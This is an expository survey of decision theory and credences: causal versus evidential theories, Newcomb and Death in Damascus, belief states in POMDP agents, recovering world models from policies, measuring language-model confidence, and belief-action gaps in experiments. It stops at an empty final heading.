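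This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agent still has to decide how to deal with her future preferences. She can allow for what she will want later, as the maxmin agent did, and sometimes pay to limit her own options. Or she can stick to her original plan, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. To do that, she must take the million at a point when, by her own rule, the gamble is worth more. Critics such as Elga see no reason for her to do so. Philosophers still disagree about whether these drawbacks are worse than dismissing the Allais preferences as irrational.

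### Inferring credences without knowing the rule

The agent who pays 25 for a ticket on H and 25 for a ticket on not-H could have an exact credence of 0.5 and the risk function p², or she could be a maxmin agent whose credence in H ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. For any act whose outcome depends only on H, both rules give the utility of the worse outcome plus a quarter of the difference in utility between the two outcomes. An observer therefore cannot tell from her bets on H, whatever the stakes, whether she has an exact credence and is cautious about risk or has no exact credence.

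A ticket that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads can distinguish the two agents. The risk-averse agent values it at 25, the same as the ticket on H, whereas the maxmin agent values it at 50. More generally, as long as r is strictly increasing, an agent who follows Buchak's rule would rather stake a prize on whichever event she thinks more likely. We can therefore still measure her credence using Savage's comparisons with sequences of coin tosses, though not from the prices she puts on bets. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) extends Ramsey's method to measure both the beliefs and the risk attitudes of such agents.

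Even this method requires the observer to know what kind of rule the agent follows. If she follows maxmin, comparing the ticket on H with coin tosses reveals only the lowest probability in her range for H, and the observer needs a ticket on not-H to find the highest. If she uses Ellsberg's index instead, he will get a range that is too narrow, and observing more of her choices cannot correct it. The number of proposed rules is also growing. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, extends Buchak's theory to a wider family of rules.

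Asking the agent for her probabilities doesn't avoid the problem if she is rewarded for accuracy, because choosing what to report is then a decision too. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) shows that a set of probability functions alone is not enough for either the forecaster or the person using the forecast to make a decision. Suppose a maxmin agent must report a probability for black in the Ellsberg urn and is penalised by the Brier score. She reports 0.5, because its expected penalty is 0.25 under every function in her set, while any other report has a higher expected penalty under at least one of them. If someone asks her about red separately, she reports 1/3, because she knows the proportion of red balls. But if she is offered a prize on one colour or the other, she picks red, even though she reported a higher probability for black and has used the same beliefs and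 the same rule throughout. An observer who assumed that she maximises expected utility would conclude that she had either misreported her beliefs or failed to act on them.

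## Credences about one's own acts and their effects

Someone who makes an appointment with a doctor is more likely to be ill than someone who doesn't. Making the appointment is evidence that she is ill, although staying at home wouldn't make her healthier. Her credence that she is ill is therefore higher conditional on making the appointment than it is unconditionally. When an act is evidence about the state of the world, a decision rule has to specify whether conditional or unconditional credences should weight the outcomes.

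*Evidential decision theory*, of which Jeffrey's theory is the best-known version, uses the agent's credence in each state given the act:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

*Causal decision theory* uses her credences in hypotheses about what her acts would bring about:

U(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(a, k)

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes each hypothesis k as a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. Her act can be evidence about which hypothesis is true, but it can't make one true.

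The two formulas usually agree. The student deciding whether to study had a credence of 0.9 in passing if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that she will pass either way, 0.6 that she will pass only if she studies, and 0.1 that she will fail either way. Both formulas then give studying a value of 7.2 and not studying a value of 4.4. Now suppose that studying has no effect on the result and is only a sign that she is the kind of student who passes anyway. The evidential values stay the same, but the causal value of not studying is now 2 higher than the causal value of studying, because either result is worth 2 more to her without the work.

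### Newcomb's problem

The most famous conflict between the two theories is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor, who is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both.

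| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If her utility is proportional to money, the evidential values are:

V(one) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let c be her credence that the million is there. Nothing she does now can change whether it is, so c is the same for both acts:

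U(one) = c × 1,000,000

U(both) = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever c is. The evidential formula favours taking only one as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal theorists reply that the first group mostly had a million dollars in the opaque box when they chose, and the second group mostly didn't. Whatever their box held, everyone would have left with $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one. The agent already knows that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise her to take both, whatever he saw, so she may as well follow that advice.

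The causal argument is stronger for the choice in front of her, because the difference in winnings comes from what the predictor did earlier. The record matters more if she can still influence him. Before he fills the box, causal decision theory also favours committing to take only one box, if she can do so in a way he will detect.

Some evidentialists agree that she should take both boxes and argue that their formula, properly applied, supports this. Suppose the predictor relies on an inclination that she can notice in herself. Once she has taken that inclination into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about his prediction, so her credence in the million is the same given either act. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this defence, which works only if she has access to whatever the predictor used. *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects both theories in favour of *functional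 decision theory*, on which an agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different result. But a full version of that theory requires an account of what would be true if something logically impossible were the case, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Joyce's representation theorem

Evidential decision theory long had a formal advantage over causal decision theory, because Bolker's theorem gave it a better foundation than any its rival had. Allan Gibbard had adapted Savage's theorem for causal decision theory, adding the conditions that the agent is certain what each act would lead to in each state and certain that her acts don't affect the states. But his version kept Savage's impossible acts. Brad Armendt had adapted a theorem by Peter Fishburn that requires acts able to compensate for anything. For example, there would have to be something the agent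 could do that left her indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, avoids both requirements. Joyce starts with two rankings of propositions under various suppositions, one by how likely the agent considers them and one by how desirable. Under each supposition, the rankings must satisfy an extended version of Bolker's conditions. Further axioms connect different suppositions. For instance, supposing something may change her beliefs but not her basic desires, and her preferences must not imply comparisons of likelihood that contradict her beliefs. If she satisfies all the axioms, her credences under each supposition are unique, and so are her utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

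An act's value is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences on the supposition that she performs it. The two theories differ in how she supposes the act. A person about to take both of Newcomb's boxes can think, "If I am in fact going to take one, the million is probably there". She can also think, "If I were to take one, I would probably get nothing". In the first thought she treats the act as evidence, and in the second as a cause. Joyce's theorem covers both kinds of supposition, so it removes the formal advantage of evidential decision theory without showing that causal decision theory is correct. Like his extension of Bolker's theorem, it starts from the agent's comparative beliefs, so a constructivist can't use it to derive credences from preferences alone.

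The theorem also solves a problem about decisions already made. The usual definition of P(s | a) divides by P(a), so P(s | a) is undefined if the agent is certain that she won't do a. Someone who has firmly decided on the first of three options therefore can't say which of the other two would have been better news. Joyce uses conditional credences that remain defined even when the condition has a credence of zero.

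### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

The usual definition of P(s | a) assumes that the agent has a credence in her own act. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn hold that she shouldn't have one while she is deliberating, which Levi sums up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". An observer may think it 70% likely that a diner will order white wine, and so may the diner that morning. But on their view, once she is choosing between red and white, she should have no credence that she will order either. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, calls this the strong thesis, to distinguish it from a weaker one that excludes only credences of 0 and 1.

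Spohn's argument starts from the betting account of credence. Suppose the diner values white wine 4 units more than red. A bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15 would net her 5, so she should take it and order red. A bet on red that costs 4 and pays 6 would net her only 2, so she should refuse it and order white. Both bets have the same odds, since the price is two thirds of the prize in each. Because her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the odds, there is no betting rate to identify with her credence.

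Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option she prefers:

1. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she orders white. If she takes the bet and orders white, she gains at any price below 10 and breaks even at 10.
2. Her highest price is therefore the whole prize, which gives a betting rate of 1. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will order white.
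3. According to Levi, an option that she is certain she won't take isn't available to her. Red therefore drops out, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to exclude.

Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that she has a credence in either act. He accepts that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. She could have some other kind of credence in her acts without contradiction, but he thinks it would be useless for deliberation.

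Rabinowicz objects that Levi shows only that the agent would accept the bet *combined with* ordering white. A driver stuck behind a lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi replies that the combination is one of the agent's options, so she has no reason to doubt that she can carry it out. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for her options, because the offer of a bet can change what she expects to do, and he concludes that credences aren't always betting rates.

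Rabinowicz also describes a bet that gives the diner no extra reason to order either wine. She agrees to a price for a bet that pays £10 if she orders red, with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If her credence in red is 0.3 and the price is £C, buying is worth £(3 − C) to her and selling is worth £(C − 3). By the maxmin rule, she will agree only if C is 3, since at any other price one of the two has a negative value. This shows that credences in one's own acts can be connected to betting in principle, though Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain, so it is not a practical way to measure anyone's credence.

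Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that the strong thesis makes credences disappear for no reason. The diner's credence of 0.7 that she will choose white disappears when she picks up the menu, although she has learned nothing that undermines it. Credences about the effects of her choice must disappear too. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will worry. He adds that a deliberating agent usually has better evidence about her choice than anyone else, because she can notice which way she is leaning. And even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she can't be certain what she will choose until she has worked out which option is rational, which may take time.

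Spohn has a simpler argument, that an agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, and so has no use for its probability. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he replies, in a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019), that we can prevent it without banning credences in acts, as long as an act's probability never enters the calculation of its own expected utility. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) he goes further and argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create her own evidence for them. By deciding to take both boxes, she gives herself a reason to believe that she will, and this reason can outweigh any earlier evidence that she wouldn't.

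This dispute is partly about the meanings of "credence" and "deliberation". Liu and Price defend the view that deliberation excludes prediction, but only on certain familiar understandings of those terms. Levi and Spohn are right about the diner if a credence must set a betting rate, but she can clearly have one if a credence is a degree of confidence that responds to evidence. Whether such a credence would be useless is a separate question, and in some decisions it determines which act looks best.

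### Death in Damascus

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which a man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Weeks ago, Death wrote a city in his appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and he will die if and only if he is in that city tomorrow.

Suppose the predictions are 99% reliable, survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. Let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x). The causal value of staying in Damascus equals this credence, because he survives there if Death is in Aleppo. The causal value of going to Aleppo is 1 minus this credence.

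| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death will be there | Causal value of staying | Causal value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.892 |

The agent should do the opposite of what he expects to do, whether that is going or staying. As Joyce requires, the causal formula leaves out his credence in an act, but that credence changes the other credences that the formula uses. It also changes them in Newcomb's problem, but this makes no difference to his choice, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever his credences are.

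Solomon points out in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the man will regret whatever he decides. Once he decides on Aleppo and updates on that decision, his credence that Death is there is 0.99. Fusco shows in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this happens generally when causal theorists state their theory in terms of what would happen if the agent acted. After the agent updates on her act, her credence about what it would lead to equals the evidential theorist's P(s | a). The evidential formula uses that credence from the beginning, so it gives both cities a value of 0.01 throughout, whichever way the man is leaning.

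In Joyce's solution, causal decision theory tells an agent how to *evaluate* her acts at any moment, but she should act on the evaluation only when it reflects all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence from her own inclinations. He uses a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the agent raises her credence in any act that looks better than her current prospects overall, revises her other credences to match, and evaluates the acts again until nothing changes. The man in Damascus reaches this equilibrium at a credence of 0.5 in each city, and he may then choose either.

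Joyce applies the same method to a case devised by Andy Egan. An agent must decide whether to shoot at a king. Killing him has utility 10, missing has utility −10 and refraining has utility 0. Her credence is 0.3 that she has a brain lesion that would make her miss. Of people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. At first, shooting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But given that she shoots, her credence in the lesion is 0.75, and the expected utility of shooting is −5. Egan concludes that causal decision theory wrongly recommends shooting. Joyce answers that the agent should keep deliberating until her credence in the lesion is 0.5, when both acts have an expected utility of 0 and either is permissible.

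At that point, her credence that she will shoot depends on how she interprets her own leanings. If she treats them purely as evidence about herself and holds fixed her credences that she has the lesion given each act, her credence that she will shoot is 0.6. If she instead holds fixed how the lesion affects people's choices, it is 0.4. Joyce prefers the second method but has no conclusive argument against the first.

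This makes causal decision theory consistent, but its results are still uncomfortable. Egan thinks refraining is her only rational choice, but Joyce's theory permits her to shoot. The man in Damascus values each city at 0.5, as though he had an even chance of surviving, even though he is 99% sure he will die. A causal theorist can reply that these values are only for comparing acts and aren't forecasts, but that is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks the evidential value of 0.01 better reflects his prospects.

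In Joyce's account, credences in acts are predictions during deliberation, but at equilibrium they measure how strongly the agent's motives favour each act and are "no longer straight predictions". This is a partial concession to Levi, because the final values aren't ordinary credences. The earlier credences still help to explain why the man keeps changing his mind, even though no ordinary bet could have measured them. But an observer who sees him leave for Aleppo can't conclude that he thought it safer, because at equilibrium he considered the two cities equally dangerous.

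## Where probabilities sit in artificial agents

An observer has to infer the credences of the man in Damascus from what he says and does, because nobody can read them off his brain. Engineers can inspect every number inside an artificial agent. In some agents, the programmers designed one of those numbers to be a credence. Others learned how to act through training and contain no number that anyone has labelled as a probability. Language models have several numbers that could be interpreted as a credence, and these often conflict.

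### Agents that store credences

A robot in an office building can't always tell which corridor it is in, because many of them look alike. The usual model of this predicament is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

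- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s
- Ω, the possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

The agent never sees the state itself. Instead it keeps a *belief state* b, which gives a credence b(s) to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new one:

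b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that best explain the observation, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new credences add up to 1. This is conditionalisation, with an allowance for changes that the agent causes.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look the same. The agent starts with a credence of 1/3 in each of those three and tries to move east. It goes east 90% of the time and west 10% of the time, but stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. If it doesn't see the goal, its credences in the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result,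 they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although every square it has seen looked the same.

In their best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one of them, and opening that door costs 100. Opening the other pays 10. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so its credence depends only on how many more it has heard from one side than from the other:

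| Lead in growls | Credence that the tiger is on that side | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent does better to listen again for a reward of −1. If the second growl also comes from the left, the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7.

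This short calculation covers only one door, whereas a full plan also covers everything that could happen later. The two agree in the repeating version of the game that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, where opening a door moves the tiger at random and starts a new round, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best plan in that version is to listen until one side is two growls ahead. If the game instead ended when a door opened, and later rewards counted in full, the agent should listen a third time at a credence of 0.97, because listening is worth about 7.8 if it plays well afterwards. In the repeating game a third listen isn't worthwhile, because it also delays the next round.

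The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With two steps left in the repeating game, the agent never gains by opening a door first. It can listen now and still open a door on the last step, but if it opens one now, it will then have no idea where the tiger is. A credence of 0.97 can therefore justify opening the door in one game and listening in another.

In an agent built this way, the credence is a cause of the choice. If an engineer overwrites 0.97 with 0.5, the agent will listen instead of opening the door. (An agent with the wrong T or O can update perfectly and still be miscalibrated.) However, Kaelbling and colleagues show how to replace the belief state with a *plan graph*, which for the tiger problem amounts to a counter. It adds one for a growl on the left, subtracts one for a growl on the right, and opens a door when the count reaches plus or minus two. The counter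 behaves exactly like the original agent but stores no probability.

The two designs behave differently when the world changes. If listening becomes only 65% reliable, the best plan is to wait for a lead of five growls. An agent that stores the model and can plan with it needs only the new figure to find this plan. The old counter would still open a door at a lead of two, when the correct credence is 0.78 and opening is worth −14.7. The credence of 0.97 explains why the designers built the counter as they did, but it only summarizes the counter's own behavior. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to have an internal belief over possible states and a way to update it. The counter meets this requirement only if its position counts as a belief.

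### What a competent policy reveals

Many trained agents consist of a *policy*, which maps the agent's history and current goal to an action. The policy need not contain anything labelled as a credence or a transition probability. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

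Imagine a robot that works near a sticking door, which opens on 70% of pushes. The observer wants to find this figure, but all he can do is give the robot goals and watch its first move. He tells it to achieve either of the following:

- Turn left, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open at most r times.
- Turn right, then push the door on ten occasions and have it open more than r times.

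The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the more likely option. The first option has a probability of 0.35 when r is 6, so a competent robot turns right, and 0.62 when r is 7, so it turns left. This switch shows that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

This assumes that the robot chooses perfectly, but Richens and colleagues need only a limited failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the agent doesn't randomise and always sees the current state, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. If P is the true probability of a transition, the observer's estimate is then wrong by at most

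√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the door example, the first turn adds one step and each push adds two (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the right result), so 100 pushes make 201 steps. The error is at most about 0.05 with a failure rate of 10% and 0.065 with a failure rate of 50%, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must have learned a good deal about its environment.

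The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the door injures someone on one push in 1,000, the permitted error is more than three times that probability, so the robot could meet the standard without having learned about the danger. High-stakes decisions often depend on probabilities this small. The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. An agent that is perfect at one-step goals needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that useful bounds on the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

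Their experiments suggest that the method can work when the assumptions fail. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, covers agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that can't see the state. This result holds because the goals still refer to the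 true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing how the world works.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that assuming a single failure rate is realistic. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check what an agent knows but not to learn something that only the agent knows.

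This resembles a representation theorem because it derives probabilities from choices. But a representation theorem assumes that preferences are consistent and finds credences that fit them, which may be far from the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, and they recover the true probability that the door opens. A robot that believed the door opens half the time would turn left when r is 5, and would have a 15% chance of success instead of 85%. The theorem would not apply to that robot because it is not competent enough. The observer also avoids the problem of the farmer whose bets fitted two different credences, because he sets the goals himself and the theorem assumes that the agent is good at achieving them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that also relies on knowing the agent's utility. That theorem shows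 that an observer can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from an agent that adapts well to enough changes in it.

Richens and colleagues can instead recover an agent's opinions by assuming that its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world. This requires less than Savage's axioms do, since the agent needn't have a complete ranking of options. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

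Even the original theorem shows only that the policy *contains* the information, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the agent plans with a model. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy all the conditions, and an observer could recover the 70% from it, even though looking up an action involves no estimation.

### Four numbers from a language model

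A language model writes one token at a time, picking each according to the probabilities it has just calculated. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods that could measure how confident a model is that, for example, it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. Research on the internal workings of models provides a fourth.

She can ask the model to reply with T or F and look up the probabilities of those two tokens. If T has 0.72 and F has 0.08, T's share of their total is 0.9. This takes a single run, but she needs access to the model's output probabilities. The result measures how likely the model is to write T, which isn't the same as its credence in rain. A model with a credence of 0.7 in rain that always gives the more likely answer would put almost all its probability on T. A base model might give a common misconception a higher probability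 than the truth because people write the misconception more often.

She can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. This needs no special access, and the answers reflect any reasoning the model writes out first. But she needs many runs, because with ten samples and a true rate of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If T has a probability of 0.7 and F has 0.3, the model will answer T about 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and always at 0.

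The easiest way to find a model's credence is to ask it for a percentage. But a reply of "70%" is text like any other, so it reflects what training has taught the model to write about its own confidence. Even an honest answer may not reveal the credence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a policy honest if it only ever gives an answer that is most likely according to the agent's own model of the world. By that definition, agents with credences of 0.51 and 0.99 in rain can both honestly answer "yes" when asked whether it will rain.

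The last method uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. A researcher collects the activations for many sentences that she knows to be true or false and trains a *probe*, a separate and usually simple model, to tell the two groups apart. She then gives the probe only the activations for "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" and reads its output as a degree of confidence. The output measures how closely those activations resemble the ones for true sentences in the training set, which can't include sentences about tomorrow's weather because she doesn't yet know whether they are true.

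For a single model, the token probability of T could therefore be 0.98, all ten sampled answers could be T, the stated confidence could be 70% and a probe could give 0.6, without any malfunction. Pal and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which method is best. In their tests, token probabilities were clearly the worst calibrated, while sampling and stated confidence did about equally well. But they sampled repeatedly only from the three models with published weights, so the methods' averages cover different sets of models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found stated percentages far worse than token probabilities, so the ranking evidently depends on the models, the questions and how the researcher asks for the number.

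### Criteria for a belief

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce. A model might likewise predict text better if it keeps track of what is true.

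Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for a language model's beliefs in its activations. Offering a model money doesn't help reveal its beliefs, because it can't receive payment and may not care about it, and because models did little except produce text when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote. The second reason has weakened as models have begun to use tools and carry out tasks with many steps, but the problem of payment remains. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

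*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right about things the model ought to be right about. Settled facts make this easy to test, but their truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negations.

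*Coherence* requires the values for related sentences to fit together, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A researcher can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, though nobody knows which it is. Burns and colleagues based a probe on this idea. But coherence alone can't identify belief, because values that track what most Westerners believe can pass much the same tests as values that track what is true.

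*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Otherwise a probe trained on known facts is of little use on the questions where people most want to know a model's opinion. The evidence is discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true sentences from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which better decoding techniques might make easier to meet.

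*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in working out what to write. This criterion separates the four numbers most sharply. Token probabilities can be accurate, and they add up to 1 within a single reply. The probabilities of T for a sentence and for its negation needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. But token probabilities are the model's output, so the model can't have relied on them to produce it. Nor can it have relied on the frequency of an answer, which is a count of outputs.

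A stated percentage also begins as output, but it then becomes part of the model's input for the next token. If a model writes "70%" and then chooses an umbrella, the number may have influenced the choice. If someone asks for the percentage in one conversation and offers the choice in another, the number can't have had that effect, so any agreement between the percentage and the choice must come from something inside the model that affects both.

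That leaves the activations, which researchers can change to test whether the model uses the information in them. Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark a sentence as true or false and checked whether the model's verdict on the sentence changed. This is good evidence about verdicts, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the wider role of a belief is harder to test. Accurate beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to tell the truth or to deceive, so a researcher who alters a belief must also know the model's goal to predict how its behaviour should change.

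## Testing whether a stated belief guides action

An observer can compare a model's stated beliefs with its choices without altering its activations. The comparison requires an *elicited probability*, which is the probability an agent gives when asked, and a choice that ought to depend on it. A mismatch between the two is a *belief-action gap*. Economists measured such gaps in people, mostly by having them play simple games for money, long before anyone looked for them in language models.

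### Best responses to stated beliefs

Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had pairs of students play the same game 60 times. Each player picked green or red without seeing the other's choice. The first player in each pair earned the following points, worth 5 cents each:

| | Opponent picks green | Opponent picks red |
|---|---|---|
| Pick green | 6 | 3 |
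| Pick red | 3 | 5 |

If her credence that her opponent will pick green is g, picking green has an expected payoff of 3 + 3g points and picking red has one of 5 − 2g. She should pick green if g is above 0.4. The choice with the highest expected payoff, given her belief about her opponent, is her *best response*. Before each choice, the students wrote down a probability for each colour and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a proper scoring rule.

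The 28 students made 1,680 choices, of which 1,272 (about 76%) were best responses to the beliefs they had just stated. Tossing a coin would have produced 50%. Nyarko and Schotter also tried to predict the choices from the opponent's past moves, assuming that a player expects her opponent either to repeat his last move or to pick each colour as often as he had before. The predictions from each assumption matched only about 55% of the choices.

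Agreement is lower in some games that people play only once. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 such games with three options for each player, and failed to best respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of them. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), subjects best responded 67.2% of the time in ten games of the same size.

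These rates aren't directly comparable, because random choice produces more best responses when there are fewer options. Suppose that a share k of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random. With n options, the rate of best responses is then k + (1 − k)/n, which gives these values of k:

| | Options | Best responses | Random choice | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 50% | 51% |
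| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |

On this measure, the first and third studies agree. The measure is crude because people make more mistakes when less is at stake. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random errors in a statistical model of both beliefs and choices, and still rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent. Their subjects' stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their choices did.

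In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) structured their subjects' deliberation before each choice to make the choice more consistent with their stated values and beliefs. Even then, only just over half of the choices were best responses.

### Beliefs that vary from one moment to the next

A person can have a belief that guides her choices and still fail these tests if the belief isn't a single number. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) had 55 people choose one of four labelled boxes. A participant won 7 euros if she chose a different box from a randomly selected person in an earlier experiment, so her best response was the box she thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Participants saw the choices of up to 360 earlier players. They chose the best response about 68% of the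 time however much information they saw, although Wolff and Folli had expected more information to make their choices fit their beliefs better.

They then proposed that people have a spread of possible probabilities in mind and draw one from it whenever they need a belief. Someone might think at lunch that her football team has a 60% chance of winning and on the way home that it has a 33% chance, without learning anything in between. Suppose she should bet on the team if its chance is above 50%, and 70% of her draws are above 50%. If she draws once to state her belief and again to decide, the two draws fall on the same side of 50% with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An observer would find her inconsistent 42% of the time, even though both answers came from the same state of mind.

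This also explains why information didn't help on average. Evidence that supports what someone already expected narrows the spread, but contrary evidence can widen it. Wolff and Folli devised this explanation after seeing the result, so their follow-up experiment provides better evidence. They asked people for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information. People often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would.

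### Incentives, hedging and the effect of asking

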